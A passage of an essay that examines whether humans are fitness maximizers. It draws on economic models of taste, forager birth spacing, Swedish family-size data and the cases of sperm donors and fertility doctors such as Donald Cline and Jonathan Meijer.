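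A commenter called Tim argued under Yudkowsky's essay that organisms are fitness maximizers as well as adaptation-executers. He compared them to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which maximizes the value of its position by executing instructions. Likewise, he thought, organisms maximize their expected fitness by executing adaptations, and they fail in new surroundings because their expectations are wrong.

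Another reader replied that Deep Blue evaluates each position for how well it is doing in the game. People think about food, safety and finding a mate instead of evaluating their acts for fitness. In a natural environment, these aims usually lead to reproduction.

Tim answered that every maximizer has to use proxies for its target, and that Deep Blue's estimates could be wrong too. That is a fair point, because Deep Blue could seldom see to the end of the game. It judged most positions by proxies for winning, such as the pieces on the board and the safety of the king.

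But a chess program treats its proxies differently from the way the woman treats her ice cream. The program relies on the value of its pieces only until it finds a forced checkmate, and it will then give up even its queen to win. The woman knows that her ice cream does nothing for her fitness, and she still wants it just as much.

Tim also pointed to behaviour. He wrote that a man will act as though he cares about his fitness if someone threatens his son or kicks the man himself in the testicles. Z. M. Davis replied that being kicked in the testicles hurts. Selection explains why it hurts, but once we know that it does, considering fitness doesn't help us predict what the man will do. Davis also objected that Tim's claim would fit anything a person did.

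Tooby and Cosmides offer a plausible explanation for why it is tempting to assume, mistakenly, that people pursue whatever selection seemed to pursue. Some parts of the mind do pursue goals, adjusting what a person does until she reaches them. Selection also works by feedback and produces results that look planned, so it can easily be confused with the pursuit of goals.

### Why wanting only descendants would have worked badly

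One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought that selection should have produced real fitness maximizers, since anything that actively maximizes its fitness will by definition have more of it. In *Information, evolution and utility*, the economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) found a condition under which this is true. If an agent fully understood the causes and probabilities in its world, wanting only descendants would serve its fitness strictly better than also wanting food or sex for their own sake.

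Nobody is born with that understanding. The chance that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth is about 2%, and it varies with age and health. A person can't learn by trial and error which nutrients lead to healthy babies, because she won't have enough babies to find out. A famine may follow even many generations of plenty. Building such facts into a brain would take a great many mutations. Making sugar taste slightly better is much easier, and if the people who like it more leave more children, the preference will spread without anybody knowing why it helps.

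Samuelson and Swinkels put this into a small model. An agent comes across some food that is risky to get. If she eats, she survives long enough to reproduce with probability *p*, and if she refuses, with probability *q*. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next. She can't observe them directly, but she forms an estimate of each, *P* and *Q*. Surviving is worth 1 to her, and eating is worth *y* in itself, so she eats whenever

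*y* + *P* − *Q* > 0

Eating whenever *p* is greater than *q* would be best for her fitness. If her estimates were perfect, she would do this with *y* = 0, and any pleasure in eating would only make her choices worse.

If her estimates are imperfect, eating may on average be the better choice among the meals she is undecided about. A little pleasure in eating will then tip her the right way, and selection will favour it. Selection will keep increasing *y* until eating and refusing are equally good on average among the meals that leave her undecided. This will happen at *y* = 0 only by coincidence.

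In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and she perceives it exactly. Refusing always gives her a one-third chance of survival, but she doesn't know this, and her estimate *Q* is a random number between 0 and 1. With *y* = 0, the meals that leave her undecided have an average *p* of 1/2, which is better than the 1/3 she gets by refusing, so she is turning down too much food. The best value of *y* is 1/3. The meals that leave her undecided then have a *p* between 0 and 2/3, with an average of 1/3, the same as for refusing.

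Her overall chances of survival follow from these numbers:

| What she values | What she knows about refusing | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Survival only | Nothing | 50.0% |
| Eating only | Nothing | 50.0% |
| Survival at 1, eating at 1/3 | Nothing | 52.5% |
| Survival only | The truth | 55.6% |

An agent who cares about two things does better here than an agent who cares about either alone. This result can hold even if she doesn't overestimate refusing. In another of their examples, the agent is right on average about both options and still does better with a nonzero *y*, because her errors don't cancel out in the cases where she is undecided.

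The pleasure of an act therefore need not match its importance for fitness. Selection has to make an act attractive only as far as people would otherwise misjudge it. If a man likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it, he needs no separate taste for courtship. Urges should be strongest where a person's own judgement is least likely to help. Samuelson and Swinkels mention blinking, which we can put off for only a few seconds, presumably because we are unlikely ever to have good information that we should not blink.

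They also explain why cashews are hard to resist on the coffee table and easy to leave in the pantry. An ancestor often had fairly good information about the dangers of hunting that day. His judgement that he could safely skip a meal was much less reliable, since a famine might be coming. It was therefore useful for his beliefs to strongly influence whether he hunted but only weakly influence whether he ate the meat in front of him. A single fixed liking for meat can't produce both effects. Suppose instead that eating a steak is worth 2 to him and leaving one uneaten in plain sight is worth -3. Once the steak is there, eating it is better than refusing by 5, so he will need a strong reason to refuse. A steak he would have to hunt for offers him only 2, so moderate danger will keep him at home.

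Something similar may have happened to the woman with the ice cream, who would not have missed it if the shop had been shut. In this model, the conflict between what tempts a person and what she thinks best was already useful to her ancestors, although people often blame such temptations on the difference between modern and ancestral surroundings.

The economist Arthur Robson, as summarized by Samuelson and Swinkels, gives a further reason why people want the means as well as the end. People have to learn from experience which foods are best locally. Someone who learned only from how many descendants she had would get a handful of results in a lifetime, too late to use them. Someone who likes the taste of certain nutrients and eats twice a day gets about 730 results a year.

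Yudkowsky's companion essay *Thou Art Godshatter* gives a similar account without the mathematics. Yudkowsky argues that a single pressure for reproduction has left people with many separate desires, each for something that used to help them reproduce.

### What happens when she learns the truth

The model bears on the ice cream because it shows how a taste can become harmful when the agent learns more. Suppose the agent learns that her chance of survival without the food is always 1/3. She now knows everything relevant, but she still has the taste that made up for her ignorance. The taste adds 1/3 to the value of eating every meal, which exactly cancels the 1/3 chance of survival she would have by refusing, so she eats however dangerous the food is. Her chance of survival falls from 52.5% to 50%. If she could switch off the taste, it would rise to 55.6%.

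Robson (2001) defines rationality as the extent to which an individual maximizes utility while using all available information, and by that definition she is perfectly rational. She has better information than before and gets more of what she wants, which includes eating, but her fitness falls. A bounded maximizer would have ignored the taste and benefited from the same information.

This agent is a partial optimizer of survival because, in the model, she wants it directly, with a weight of 1. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection would remove anyone who gave success no weight. So their model explains why people would want food as well as fitness, but it assumes that they can want fitness.

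### A concept that no ancestor had

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who commented under Soares's post, denied that this was possible for our ancestors. He wanted to explain why people don't aim at IGF with facts about evolution alone. Such an explanation would affect what we can learn from the human case about training AI.

Pope argues that selection can affect people's values only indirectly. Genes influence how a brain learns and which experiences it finds rewarding, and a person then forms her values over a single lifetime. Pope also points out that a person needs a concept of IGF before she can reliably value it, and that none of our ancestors had one. A mutation that disposed people to value IGF if they ever came to understand it would have made no difference to anyone's behaviour for thousands of generations, so selection could not have favoured it.

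Learning from reward would not have taught people to value IGF. The effects of an act on IGF may not appear for decades, and a brain learns poorly from rewards that come so late and so rarely. Pope concludes that it would be an enormous coincidence if circuits tuned to our ancestors' ideas also led modern people to value IGF once biologists had defined it. He compares this to steering a plane to a particular airport by adjusting only the shape of its fuselage at takeoff, without knowing where the airport is.

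James Payor disagreed about the concepts. He thought ancestral people did have a sense of such things as how many descendants they had and how powerful their family was, and he said some of these were among his own values. Pope granted that these notions are related to IGF but insisted they are not the same. He said the difference matters in new situations, such as the chance to donate as much as possible to a sperm bank. He also thought it was no accident that people value the notions their ancestors had more than they value IGF.

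Payor rightly corrects any suggestion that people could want only sugar, sex and the like. But his examples support Pope on the main question. A capable son-in-law makes a family more powerful without bringing it any of its own genes. A child nobody knows about adds to its father's IGF but does nothing for the family's standing.

Pope's argument is better at explaining why few people aim for IGF than at showing that nobody does. People come to want many things that no ancestor had a concept of, such as a complete set of stamps, and somebody who has read Hamilton could come to want IGF in the same way. Pope's account doesn't rule this out, but we should expect it to be about as common as other unusual enthusiasms, and natural selection would do little to explain it.

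### Do many proxies add up to an aim?

People's drives, taken together, may have made them good as-if maximizers of fitness in the environment where those drives evolved. Selection adjusted the strength of each drive to the others, so that together they served fitness about as well as they could in a creature that knew nothing about it. One might therefore call people partial optimizers of fitness, but a creature can behave as if it were maximizing fitness without wanting fitness.

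The Efe smokers wanted tobacco, and the young people of the kibbutz felt no attraction they could have acted on. There is no sign that either group had a competing wish for fitness. Most people therefore seem to optimize only proxies for fitness, though some proxies are much closer to it than others. Payor's wish for a multitude of descendants is very close. A person who has this wish for its own sake, and would give up comforts for it, is a partial optimizer of something that differs from IGF mainly in how it counts nieces, cousins and children she will never hear of.

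## Family size, from forager camps to modern Sweden

People's drives may have served fitness well where those drives evolved, even if hardly anyone wanted fitness itself. One way to check is to compare the number of children people have with the number that would leave them the most descendants. A couple with little food may end up with more living children if they have fewer births, so a small family isn't by itself evidence against maximizing. Counting descendants can help show whether parents behave as if they were maximizing fitness, though, as Symons argued, it can't show what they want.

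### When fewer births leave more survivors

Suppose food is short, and each of *n* children in a family survives to adulthood with probability 1 − 0.08*n*. The parents can then expect *n*(1 − 0.08*n*) survivors. Now suppose clean water and medicine arrive, and the probability rises to 1 − 0.02*n*.

| Children born | Expected survivors when food is short | Expected survivors when life is safe |
|---|---|---|
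| 2 | 1.68 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 2.72 | 3.68 |
| 6 | 3.12 | 5.28 |
| 8 | 2.88 | 6.72 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 8.00 |

When food is short, parents have the most surviving children, on average, if they have six. A seventh would have a 44% chance of surviving but would lower the chances of each of the other six by 8 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.48 of a child, which is slightly more than the 0.44 gained. When life is safe, a seventh child has an 86% chance of surviving and reduces the expected number of survivors among the other six by only 0.12. The best number is then 25, which is more than almost any woman could bear.

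A woman who stops at six children in the hard years could be a strict maximizer, but her granddaughter would give up fitness by stopping at six for the same reasons in the safe years.

Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, trace this way of thinking to the ornithologist David Lack, who proposed that the number of eggs birds lay matches the largest number of young they can feed. Lack tested the idea by moving hatchlings from some nests to others. If the parents had already laid the best number, adding or removing hatchlings should leave fewer survivors. Some such experiments found this, but in others the enlarged broods did best.

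One reason is that we have to count a parent's whole reproductive life, which takes decades for people. Kestrels with enlarged broods raised more surviving chicks that season, but they were less likely to live and breed again, and over a lifetime they lost more than they had gained. Researchers also can't move human babies between families, so they have to compare families as they find them.

### Births four years apart

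The best-known test on people concerns the !Kung, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari, whose births were on average 48 months apart. In the 1980s the anthropologist Nicholas Blurton Jones asked whether this interval was best for fitness. According to Kaplan and Lancaster (2003), he looked at pairs of siblings in which the older child had lived until the younger was born, and related the survival of both to the time between their births.

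A woman who has a child every three years instead of every four has a third more births. She ends up with fewer surviving children only if the shorter interval cuts their survival rate by more than a quarter. A cut that large is possible where a mother stops nursing one child once she is pregnant with the next. Blurton Jones found that an interval of 48 months left the most surviving children.

The anthropologists Kim Hill and Magdalena Hurtado ran a similar analysis on the Ache of Paraguay, about 540 people who lived as forest foragers until 1971. They interviewed Ache people between 1977 and 1995, cross-checked the answers, and controlled for the mother's age and weight and for the early death of the previous baby. Children born after short intervals did die more often. But according to Blurton Jones, Hawkes and O'Connell, in *Some current ideas about the evolution of the human life history*,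 the effect was much too weak to make the actual intervals optimal. By this calculation, Ache women should have had babies considerably faster than they did.

This is surprising because the Ache already had very large families. Their total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her fertile years at current birth rates, was 8.3, compared with 4.7 for the !Kung. *Controversies and Unfinished Business in Hadza Demography and Evolutionary Ecology* (Blurton Jones, 2024) gives a rate of 6.1 for the Hadza of Tanzania, based on interviews with 227 women.

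Hill and Hurtado had more success predicting when women start having children. An Ache girl who waits will be heavier when she has her first child, and heavier women have their next child sooner. But if she waits too long, she loses fertile years and may die before having any children. Their model of this tradeoff matched the observed age at first birth among the Ache, 17.5 years. With !Kung weights and death rates, it predicted about 19, which also matched the observed age. However, it predicted that Ache women would be heavier at maturity than they were.

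The anthropologist Henry Harpending criticized the !Kung result and also suggested that sexually transmitted infections had become much more common among the !Kung when herders arrived in larger numbers in the 1950s. If he is right, some !Kung families were small because the women could no longer conceive. Later studies of hunter-gatherers that looked at lifetime births instead of the intervals between births did not find that women with more births lost a larger share of their children, even among the !Kung.

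Comparisons between women can hide the harm that short birth intervals do to child survival, though. Suppose a healthy woman has a child every three years and 80% of them survive. In 24 years she has eight births and 6.4 survivors. A weaker woman has a child every four years and 70% survive, which gives her six births and 4.2 survivors. If she had given birth every three years, only 50% would have survived, leaving her with 4, so she did better by waiting. The healthy woman did better with three-year intervals, since six births can't leave more than six survivors. But a researcher who compares the two will see shorter intervals together with better survival, and may conclude that the weaker woman should have had children more often.

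Kaplan and Lancaster think something like this could explain the Ache result. They cite a study of Gambian women in which those with more haemoglobin after a birth had both shorter birth intervals and more surviving children. Help from relatives can also hide the harm of short intervals. If a grandmother helps whichever daughter has had too many babies too fast, the babies survive and the data don't show that the daughter made a mistake.

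Other errors run the opposite way. Parents who lose a baby often have another soon afterwards, so a researcher may think that frequent births caused children's deaths when the deaths led to the births. Hill and Hurtado therefore allowed for the death of the previous baby.

Hill and Hurtado also suggested that the Ache may have been living through a period of plenty. They calculated that with births 48 months apart, 67% of children would have to die before adulthood to keep a population from growing, and said that nobody had ever observed such high mortality in a traditional population. They inferred that forager populations may often have grown fast and then crashed. Birth spacing suited to the average of good and bad times would look too long to anyone who studied the population only in good times.

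The evidence that foragers had the best family size for fitness is mixed, but it does suggest that their fertility responded sensibly to food and health. Much of this happened without planning, because a woman is less likely to conceive if she is thin, losing weight, working very hard or breastfeeding intensively. According to Kaplan and Lancaster, people who get as much food as they can over their lives, and share it sensibly within the family, will also tend to maximize their fitness as long as food is the only form of wealth and more food leads to more births. A !Kung mother who wanted only to feed the children she had could have spaced her births like a fitness maximizer, so we can't infer from the spacing that she wanted descendants.

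### Land, brothers and spare heirs

Farmers and herders can leave land or animals to their children, and each child's share shrinks when there are more heirs. We might therefore expect that a smaller family was better for fitness more often among them.

Studies of farming populations find that children in large families die more often. But Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder found only one study in which the parents with the most births had fewer surviving children than parents with somewhat fewer births. In the other studies, more births meant more surviving children, although the gain from each extra birth sometimes shrank.

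A trade-off between the number of children and their prospects is therefore not enough to make restraint optimal. In the table, each extra child lowers the others' chance of survival even when life is safe, yet parents with ten children still have four times as many survivors as parents with two. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* reported evidence of a trade-off between quantity and quality in three generations of Finns, followed through church registers from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The law required the clergy to keep accurate records, and few people moved away, so the researchers could count each woman's grandchildren as well as her children. The trade-off makes a large family less valuable than its size suggests, but it could still be better for fitness than a small one.

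The same goes for a study of 21,684 couples who married in Utah between 1860 and 1895. Khan quotes its main findings in *Grandmother effect and Mormon America*. Parents with more children died sooner, especially mothers, and a parent's death reduced the children's own survival and reproduction. Fewer children survived in larger families, and those who died were mostly later-born.

Brothers can still compete over an inheritance as adults. The clearest evidence comes from rural Ethiopia, where the government had redistributed land to some families. In those families, the number of siblings a man had made little difference to his reproductive success. Where sons still inherited from their parents, men with more older brothers had smaller farms and fewer children. The inheritance was probably the cause, since the number of brothers mattered only where brothers divided the land. This is better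 evidence than a simple comparison of large and small families, which may differ in health or wealth.

Mathematical models suggest that costs like these could favour having fewer children. But Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder write that parents before the modern fall in birth rates usually had many children and treated them unequally, for instance through primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits everything. Portuguese noble families of the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries gradually narrowed the inheritance until some of their sons and daughters lived as celibate priests and nuns, partly as a reserve in case an heir died. Some well-to-do parents in classical Europe abandoned babies but left secret identifying marks on them so they could reclaim them if an older sibling died.

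A fitness maximizer might well do such things, because when many children die young, having extra ones insures against the losses and takes few additional resources. But Kaplan and Lancaster suspect that parents sometimes restricted inheritance more than was good for their own fitness, since the sons and daughters they left out had fewer children or none. A father who keeps his estate whole, even though he will have several fewer grandchildren as a result, may have come to care about the estate for its own sake.

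### Four generations in Sweden

For most of preindustrial European history, wealthier people married younger and had more children. High-ranking women gave their babies to wet-nurses and, because they weren't breastfeeding, could give birth almost every year, while the wet-nurses gave birth closer to every four years. In modern economies, wealth has little or no such effect. Swedish women now have fewer than two children on average, like women in most rich countries, even though hardly any of their children die in childhood.

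The usual explanation starts from schooling. In 1958, American men with a graduate education earned about 2.3 times as much as men with only an elementary education, and by 1990 more than 3.5 times as much. Kaplan and Lancaster argue that such differences make it worthwhile to spend more on each child, especially once parents can expect the child to live long enough to use its education. Children at school also no longer help to support themselves. Maya farmers, by contrast, could not have supported more children without the work of their older ones.

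Parents of two might therefore be maximizing fitness after all, by raising two children who do so well that they leave more descendants than four neglected ones would. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment*, a review of research on when parents stop investing in their young, still presents low birth rates in industrial countries as an attempt to maximize children's long-term reproductive success, though it also mentions the opposite view.

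If the defence is right, parents who have fewer children should end up with at least as many grandchildren. A couple with four children who have an average of 1.8 children each will have 7.2 grandchildren. To match that, a couple with two children would need each of them to have an average of 3.6. A child's extra year at university or better salary helps the parents' fitness only if it eventually leads to more descendants.

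Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this on a large group of Swedes born while birth rates were falling, together with their descendants. According to Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, the researchers treated the descendants' social position separately from their number. When the original family was small, its descendants over four generations did better at school, stayed in education longer and earned more as adults, but they were hardly more likely to survive and had hardly more children. Parents who had fewer children gave their descendants a better position in society, as they may well have hoped, but reduced their own fitness.

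Small and large families in Sweden probably differed in other ways too, so we can't tell exactly how one more child would have affected the others. But the defence works only if the hidden harm to them was very large. For two children to produce as many grandchildren as four, having two extra siblings would have to halve the number of children each child later has.

A defender could also say that four generations are too few, because wealth may matter most in some rare disaster. This is possible, but if the couple with four children have twice as many descendants when the disaster comes, the richer line would have to be twice as likely to survive it to leave as many survivors. A couple insuring against such a disaster would also care about where their wealth would be safest, not just whether their children get into a good school.

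Most theories of the fall in birth rates don't claim that it serves fitness. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares several theories and notes whether each counts low fertility as adaptive. Those that don't include the theories that evolved minds have lagged behind modern surroundings, that parents are investing in skills whose returns are now unlimited, and that fertility has evolved together with inherited wealth. Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues (2002) hold that modern conditions have broken the old link between resources and births, so that people produce and consume more wealth, and have fewer children, than would maximize fitness.

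Agreement among theorists is by itself weak evidence here. *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* remarks that behavioural ecologists have tended to assume that people in industrial countries don't maximize fitness, which may partly explain why they studied such people so little. Much of the early work on low birth rates consisted of theoretical models rather than studies of real families. The Swedish data are more important because researchers used them to test the prediction on real descendants.

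Parents could still be bounded maximizers who overestimate how much a good education improves their fitness. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder say that parents behave as if spending ever more on each child will always be worthwhile, and that they seem to copy the most prestigious families around them. We could test this by telling parents about the mistake. Suppose the parents of two children read about the Swedish families and believe the findings. They learn that two more children would have roughly doubled the number of their descendants, with somewhat worse school results and lower incomes. If they had been trying to maximize fitness, they would be dismayed and would want another baby soon if they could still have one. Most parents would more likely feel reassured that they had done well by their children.

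### Many poor children or a few rich ones?

Bensinger asked whether a parent who maximized fitness might prefer many poor children to a few rich ones, since wealthier countries have lower birth rates.

*Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that in small-scale societies that live off the land, researchers have often found that wealthier people have more children, particularly wealthier men. In market economies, many studies find no difference or find that wealthier people have fewer. In Chile, for example, the women studied in *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* had finished having children. They had 2.67 on average, and those in higher social positions had fewer.

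Poor people may have more children because they spend less time in education or because contraception is harder to get, so depriving a child of money alone might not lead it to have more children. Bensinger's suggestion that poverty itself could be useful is therefore doubtful, but his argument doesn't depend on it. Raising six children is better for fitness than raising two unless each of the six has less than a third as many children as each of the two would. A maximizer in a safe country would therefore choose the large family even if growing up poor halved the children's own fertility.

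Tekofsky answered that children from bad homes seem less likely to have children of their own. Even if so, the reduction would have to exceed two thirds for two children to be a better choice than six. She also mentioned Dutch families who became extremely rich 400 years ago and have stayed rich. Perhaps wealthy parents gamble by putting everything into one or two children, in the hope of founding such a dynasty. A maximizer could do this if success brought a great number of descendants. But Tekofsky said only that the Dutch families kept their money, and in the Swedish data higher incomes brought hardly any extra descendants.

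The commenter tailcalled argued that if children in a safe country are nearly certain to survive, the most useful quality a parent can give them is probably a wish to maximize fitness themselves, which costs much less than a university degree. Yet parents who put great effort into piano lessons and mathematics rarely try to persuade their children to have eight children each, and many tell them to finish their education before having any.

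A maximizer would also feel differently about a child's suffering. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder note that evolutionary theory predicts parents will sacrifice their own well-being, and that of any one child, whenever further reproduction brings more fitness. Some parents have come close to this. Towards the end of the wet-nursing period, working women in European cities sent their babies to commercial nurses even though this greatly reduced the babies' chances of survival. Kaplan and Lancaster suggest that the women may have done it to protect older children, which is a choice between children made under severe hardship. The couple with two children face no such hardship. If they refuse to have six because each would get less attention, they are putting the happiness of particular children above the number of their descendants.

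### Will people evolve to want more children?

Tekofsky also replied that selection will eventually restore the match, because people who want children leave more descendants. She wrote that humans are fitness maximizers who are currently being "retrained".

We can work out roughly how fast this could happen. The Chilean women had 2.67 children on average, but the average child came from a larger family, because averaging over children counts a mother of six six times and leaves out childless women. The children's average equals the women's average plus the variance in family size divided by the women's average. The standard deviation was 1.36, so the variance was 1.85, and 1.85/2.67 is about 0.7. The average child's mother therefore had about 3.4 children.

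If daughters repeated their mothers' family size, the average would rise by 0.7 in one generation. They don't, because much of the difference between mothers comes from luck, health, money, religion and the men they met. Selection can raise the average only through the part of the difference that children inherit through their genes. Suppose, for illustration, that this part is a tenth. The average then rises by 0.07 children per generation, and if the spread stays the same, it will take about 14 generations, or 360 years, to add one child. If the part is three tenths, it will take about five generations, or 120 years.

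Selection would therefore add only a fifth of a child over three generations if the inherited part is a tenth, and less than two thirds of a child if it is three tenths. Family size can change much more than this within a lifetime for reasons unrelated to genes. If girls stay at school three years longer, or housing becomes more expensive, the average family could easily shrink by more than selection adds in a century.

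The genetic part of the desire for a large family is also hard to measure. Daughters from large families may want large families because they enjoyed growing up in one. That desire would spread as long as daughters kept learning it, but it could end with a single generation that preferred its neighbours' habits. A resemblance between mothers and daughters would therefore not be enough to support Tekofsky's forecast. To separate genes from upbringing, researchers compare identical with non-identical twins, or adopted children with their biological parents.

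Selection might act on the ability to have children as well as on the wish for them. *Current global status of male reproductive health* lists weaker selection for high-fertility genes among the causes of falling birth rates, and adds that fertility treatment may keep genes for poor fertility in the population. This could even help Tekofsky's argument. If clinics can give a child to most people who badly want one, sperm counts will matter less to who leaves descendants and the strength of the wish for children will matter more, though selection would still be spreading a wish for children rather than a wish for fitness.

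Even if the forecast is right and nearly everybody in the year 2400 wants as many children as they can raise, it would still be a mistake to describe people alive today as fitness maximizers. Calling the future population "retrained" implies that selection has yet to give people that desire. As tailcalled pointed out, the people whom selection would favor in the long run are a small minority now.

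## Sperm donors, fertility doctors and surrogacy: the people who come closest

If a small minority of people want fitness itself, sperm banks are a good place to look for them. A man who donates can have dozens of biological children without having to raise or even meet them. Yet the banks pay the donors, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out in *A lot of people want kids. So aren't humans "aligned" with natural selection after all?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If large numbers of men were trying to maximize their IGF, we would expect them to compete to donate, and the banks could charge them.

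A commenter under Soares's 2022 post made the same argument and thought it was blatant evidence against fitness maximizing. Another replied that sperm banks accept only 1–10% of applicants and that customers pass over many of the accepted donors. Donors also have to come in regularly and abstain from orgasm between visits, which doesn't help them find a partner. The second commenter still counted sperm banks as evidence, but weaker evidence than they first seem.

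### Who gets into a sperm bank

*An analysis of the outcome of 11 712 men applying to be sperm donors* (Pacey, Pennings and colleagues, 2023) examined the records of everyone who applied to the sperm bank Cryos in Denmark and the USA in 2018 and 2019. The researchers all work for Cryos or sit on its scientific advisory committee. Only 444 men, or 3.8%, had sperm approved for use. But Cryos rejected only about 40% of the applicants. Another 55% withdrew, stopped replying or failed to turn up, and 1% went on a waiting list.

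A man determined to have more children would not have forgotten to send back a questionnaire. We can estimate his chances from the published totals by leaving out the men who withdrew at each stage.

| Stage | Denmark | USA |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first form | 75% | 86% |
| Had good enough sperm after freezing and thawing | 59% | 90% |
| Passed the health, genetic and infection checks | 32% | 5% |
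| Chance of passing all three | 14% | 4% |

These estimates are rough, partly because men who expected to fail may have been more likely to withdraw. Still, the reply is right that most men would be rejected however keen they were.

However, the banks don't need many donors. Pacey and colleagues cite a calculation that the UK has to recruit at least 400 new donors a year. At the Danish rate, about 2,900 determined applicants would be enough, and at the American rate about 10,000. Roughly 400,000 men turn 18 in the UK each year, so the banks would need only one to three determined men in every hundred. They could then stop paying donors and perhaps start charging them, but Cryos paid about €65–70 per donation.

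The sperm bank argument therefore still supports the claim that few men would go to great lengths to raise their fitness. Such men are probably no more than a few in a hundred, and they may be far rarer, but the argument doesn't rule them out entirely. We also can't infer a particular donor's motives from the fee, because a man who would gladly have paid to donate would also take the money.

The behavior of donors and applicants is more informative. Cryos let donors limit the number of children they would create, an option of no use to a fitness maximizer. In the USA, more than half of the men who withdrew did so after their sperm had passed the test. Pacey and colleagues suggest that some of them may have applied only to get a free semen analysis. *Coping with rejection as a sperm donor* (2025) lists money, curiosity about sperm quality and altruism as the main motives researchers have found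 among donors.

Women who wanted to maximize fitness could donate eggs. *An analysis of the outcome of 2,443 women applying to be donors* (Pacey, Lassen and colleagues, 2026) found that Cryos accepted 2.5% of applicants in Florida and paid $5,000 or more per donation. Of these women, 26% withdrew, compared with 61% of the American men. The bank rejected half of the women on the first form, for example because of their age or weight. Donating eggs requires hormone treatment and a medical procedure, so it's less surprising that women expect payment. But a strict maximizer would accept that discomfort to have a child whom somebody else will raise, and a woman could donate up to six times.

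### What to ask about someone with a hundred children

A person's number of children is a large part of their fitness, but people can have many children with very different aims. Four questions help to distinguish these aims. Did the person use their resources to have more descendants? Did they give up other things they valued? Did they look for new methods when the old ones ran out? Did they also count their relatives' children toward their goal?

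A strict maximizer would do all four whenever doing so increased his IGF. A partial optimizer might spend only some of his money and keep his hobbies, but he would still care about nephews and nieces to some extent. The question about relatives best separates a wish for IGF from a wish for children of one's own. A man who wanted as many biological children as possible could give up everything for them and have no interest in whether his sister had any.

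### A doctor in Indianapolis

Donald Cline was a fertility doctor who secretly inseminated patients with his own sperm in the 1970s and 1980s. By May 2022, DNA tests had identified 94 of the resulting children. He received a one-year suspended sentence for obstruction of justice because he had lied to investigators. According to court documents, he told some of the children that he had used his own sperm about 50 times and felt he was helping women who badly wanted a baby.

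Tekofsky mentioned a doctor of this kind when she was still arguing that some people optimize for IGF. A reader had said that a real fitness maximizer would donate under a dozen false identities, each with a different ancestry, and break into laboratories to replace other men's sperm with his own. She answered that optimizing is hard, and that success depends on a person's ability to game the system relative to the system's strength. A fertility doctor is unusually well placed to game it, which might explain why he has so many more children than other people who want them.

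Gwern replied that such doctors had still left easy opportunities unused. None had lobbied colleagues, or offered them bribes, to use him as their only sperm donor. As far as Gwern knew, none had spent any money on having more offspring, and all had kept a doctor's standard of living. A doctor may accumulate a few million dollars over a career, enough to pay for a dozen surrogates. Gwern added that incompetence does not excuse this failure, since writing a cheque takes no special skill.

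Tekofsky made two points in the doctors' defence. The sperm swapping was working well, and bribing colleagues or other risky schemes might have exposed it. She had also assumed that surrogacy was mostly illegal and widely condemned, so hiring many surrogates would get a man into more trouble than swapping samples. The first point is good, because a doctor who keeps his secret can go on for years, and each colleague he bribes may report him. The second depends on the time and place. Commercial surrogacy was rare in the USA when Cline was using his own sperm, so he could hardly have hired a dozen surrogates in 1980. But he practised until 2009, when commercial surrogacy was well established in several states.

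On learning that surrogacy was legal in parts of the USA, Tekofsky said that she no longer knew what had moved the doctors.

A doctor who needs a sperm sample and has no donor that morning can produce one himself in a few minutes, without paying anybody. In the 1970s, he also had little reason to expect that cheap DNA tests would one day expose him. Anyone who valued having more offspring even slightly might do something this easy, as might someone who only wanted to avoid sending a patient home. The 94 children are therefore weak evidence of how much Cline wanted descendants. The things he didn't do are better evidence, because they would have required some sacrifice.

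Cline's known children were conceived by about 1987, and he went on practising for two more decades. Clinics were switching to frozen sperm from banks at the time, which probably made it harder to use his own. A man intent on having more descendants would have looked for another way, but there is no sign that Cline did, or that he tried to help his relatives have children. On this evidence, he achieved very high fitness without being a strict or bounded maximizer. He may have been a partial optimizer of something like having offspring, but his own explanation of what he did doesn't require that.

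### "Step by step" to 550 children

Jonathan Meijer, a Dutch musician and former schoolteacher, began donating sperm in 2007. Under Dutch guidelines, a donor should have no more than 25 children in 12 families (Medical Xpress, 2023, *Dutch court orders semen donor to stop after 550 children*). Meijer donated to at least 11 Dutch clinics and had 102 children through them. From 2015 to 2018 he also donated through Cryos, a sperm bank that had no such limit and sent semen to private addresses abroad (The Washington Times, 2023).

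He found other parents through websites. Stichting Donorkind, a Dutch foundation that represents donor-conceived people, describes one case in *Dagvaarding in kort geding* (2025), a summons that gives its side of a later lawsuit against him. In December 2010, a woman answered an advertisement by a man who called himself Maarten. He wrote that he had two donor children, and when they met he said he wanted to help five families.

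On 28 April 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a sperm donor to stop donating to new parents. Interaksyon's *Father of hundreds gets sperm donation ban from Dutch court* (2023) gives the penalty for each breach as €100,000. The judges estimated that he had between 500 and 600 children. They also told him to ask foreign clinics to destroy his stored sperm, except where it was reserved for parents who already had a child by him.

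Meijer searched for new methods more than Cline did. When he reached one clinic's limit, he went to another, and when the Dutch clinics excluded him, he continued donating abroad and privately. Philosophers treat this kind of plasticity and persistence as a mark of having a goal, but it is hard to say what Meijer's goal was.

He told the court that he had acted to help parents (Above the Law, 2023). In an interview with Perry (2024) for *The Man with 1000 Kids*, he said that he had never had the idea of having 100 or 500 children and that "it happened step by step". These statements are weak evidence because he has an obvious interest in denying that he had a plan. Even if they are true, he could have acquired the aim along the way.

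The court found that he had deliberately misled parents about how many children he had. This shows that he wanted to keep donating and knew the truth would put them off, but not why he wanted to donate. A man could have told the same lie whether he wanted to spread his genes, enjoyed being chosen, or sincerely believed that there was a shortage of donors and that the limits were foolish.

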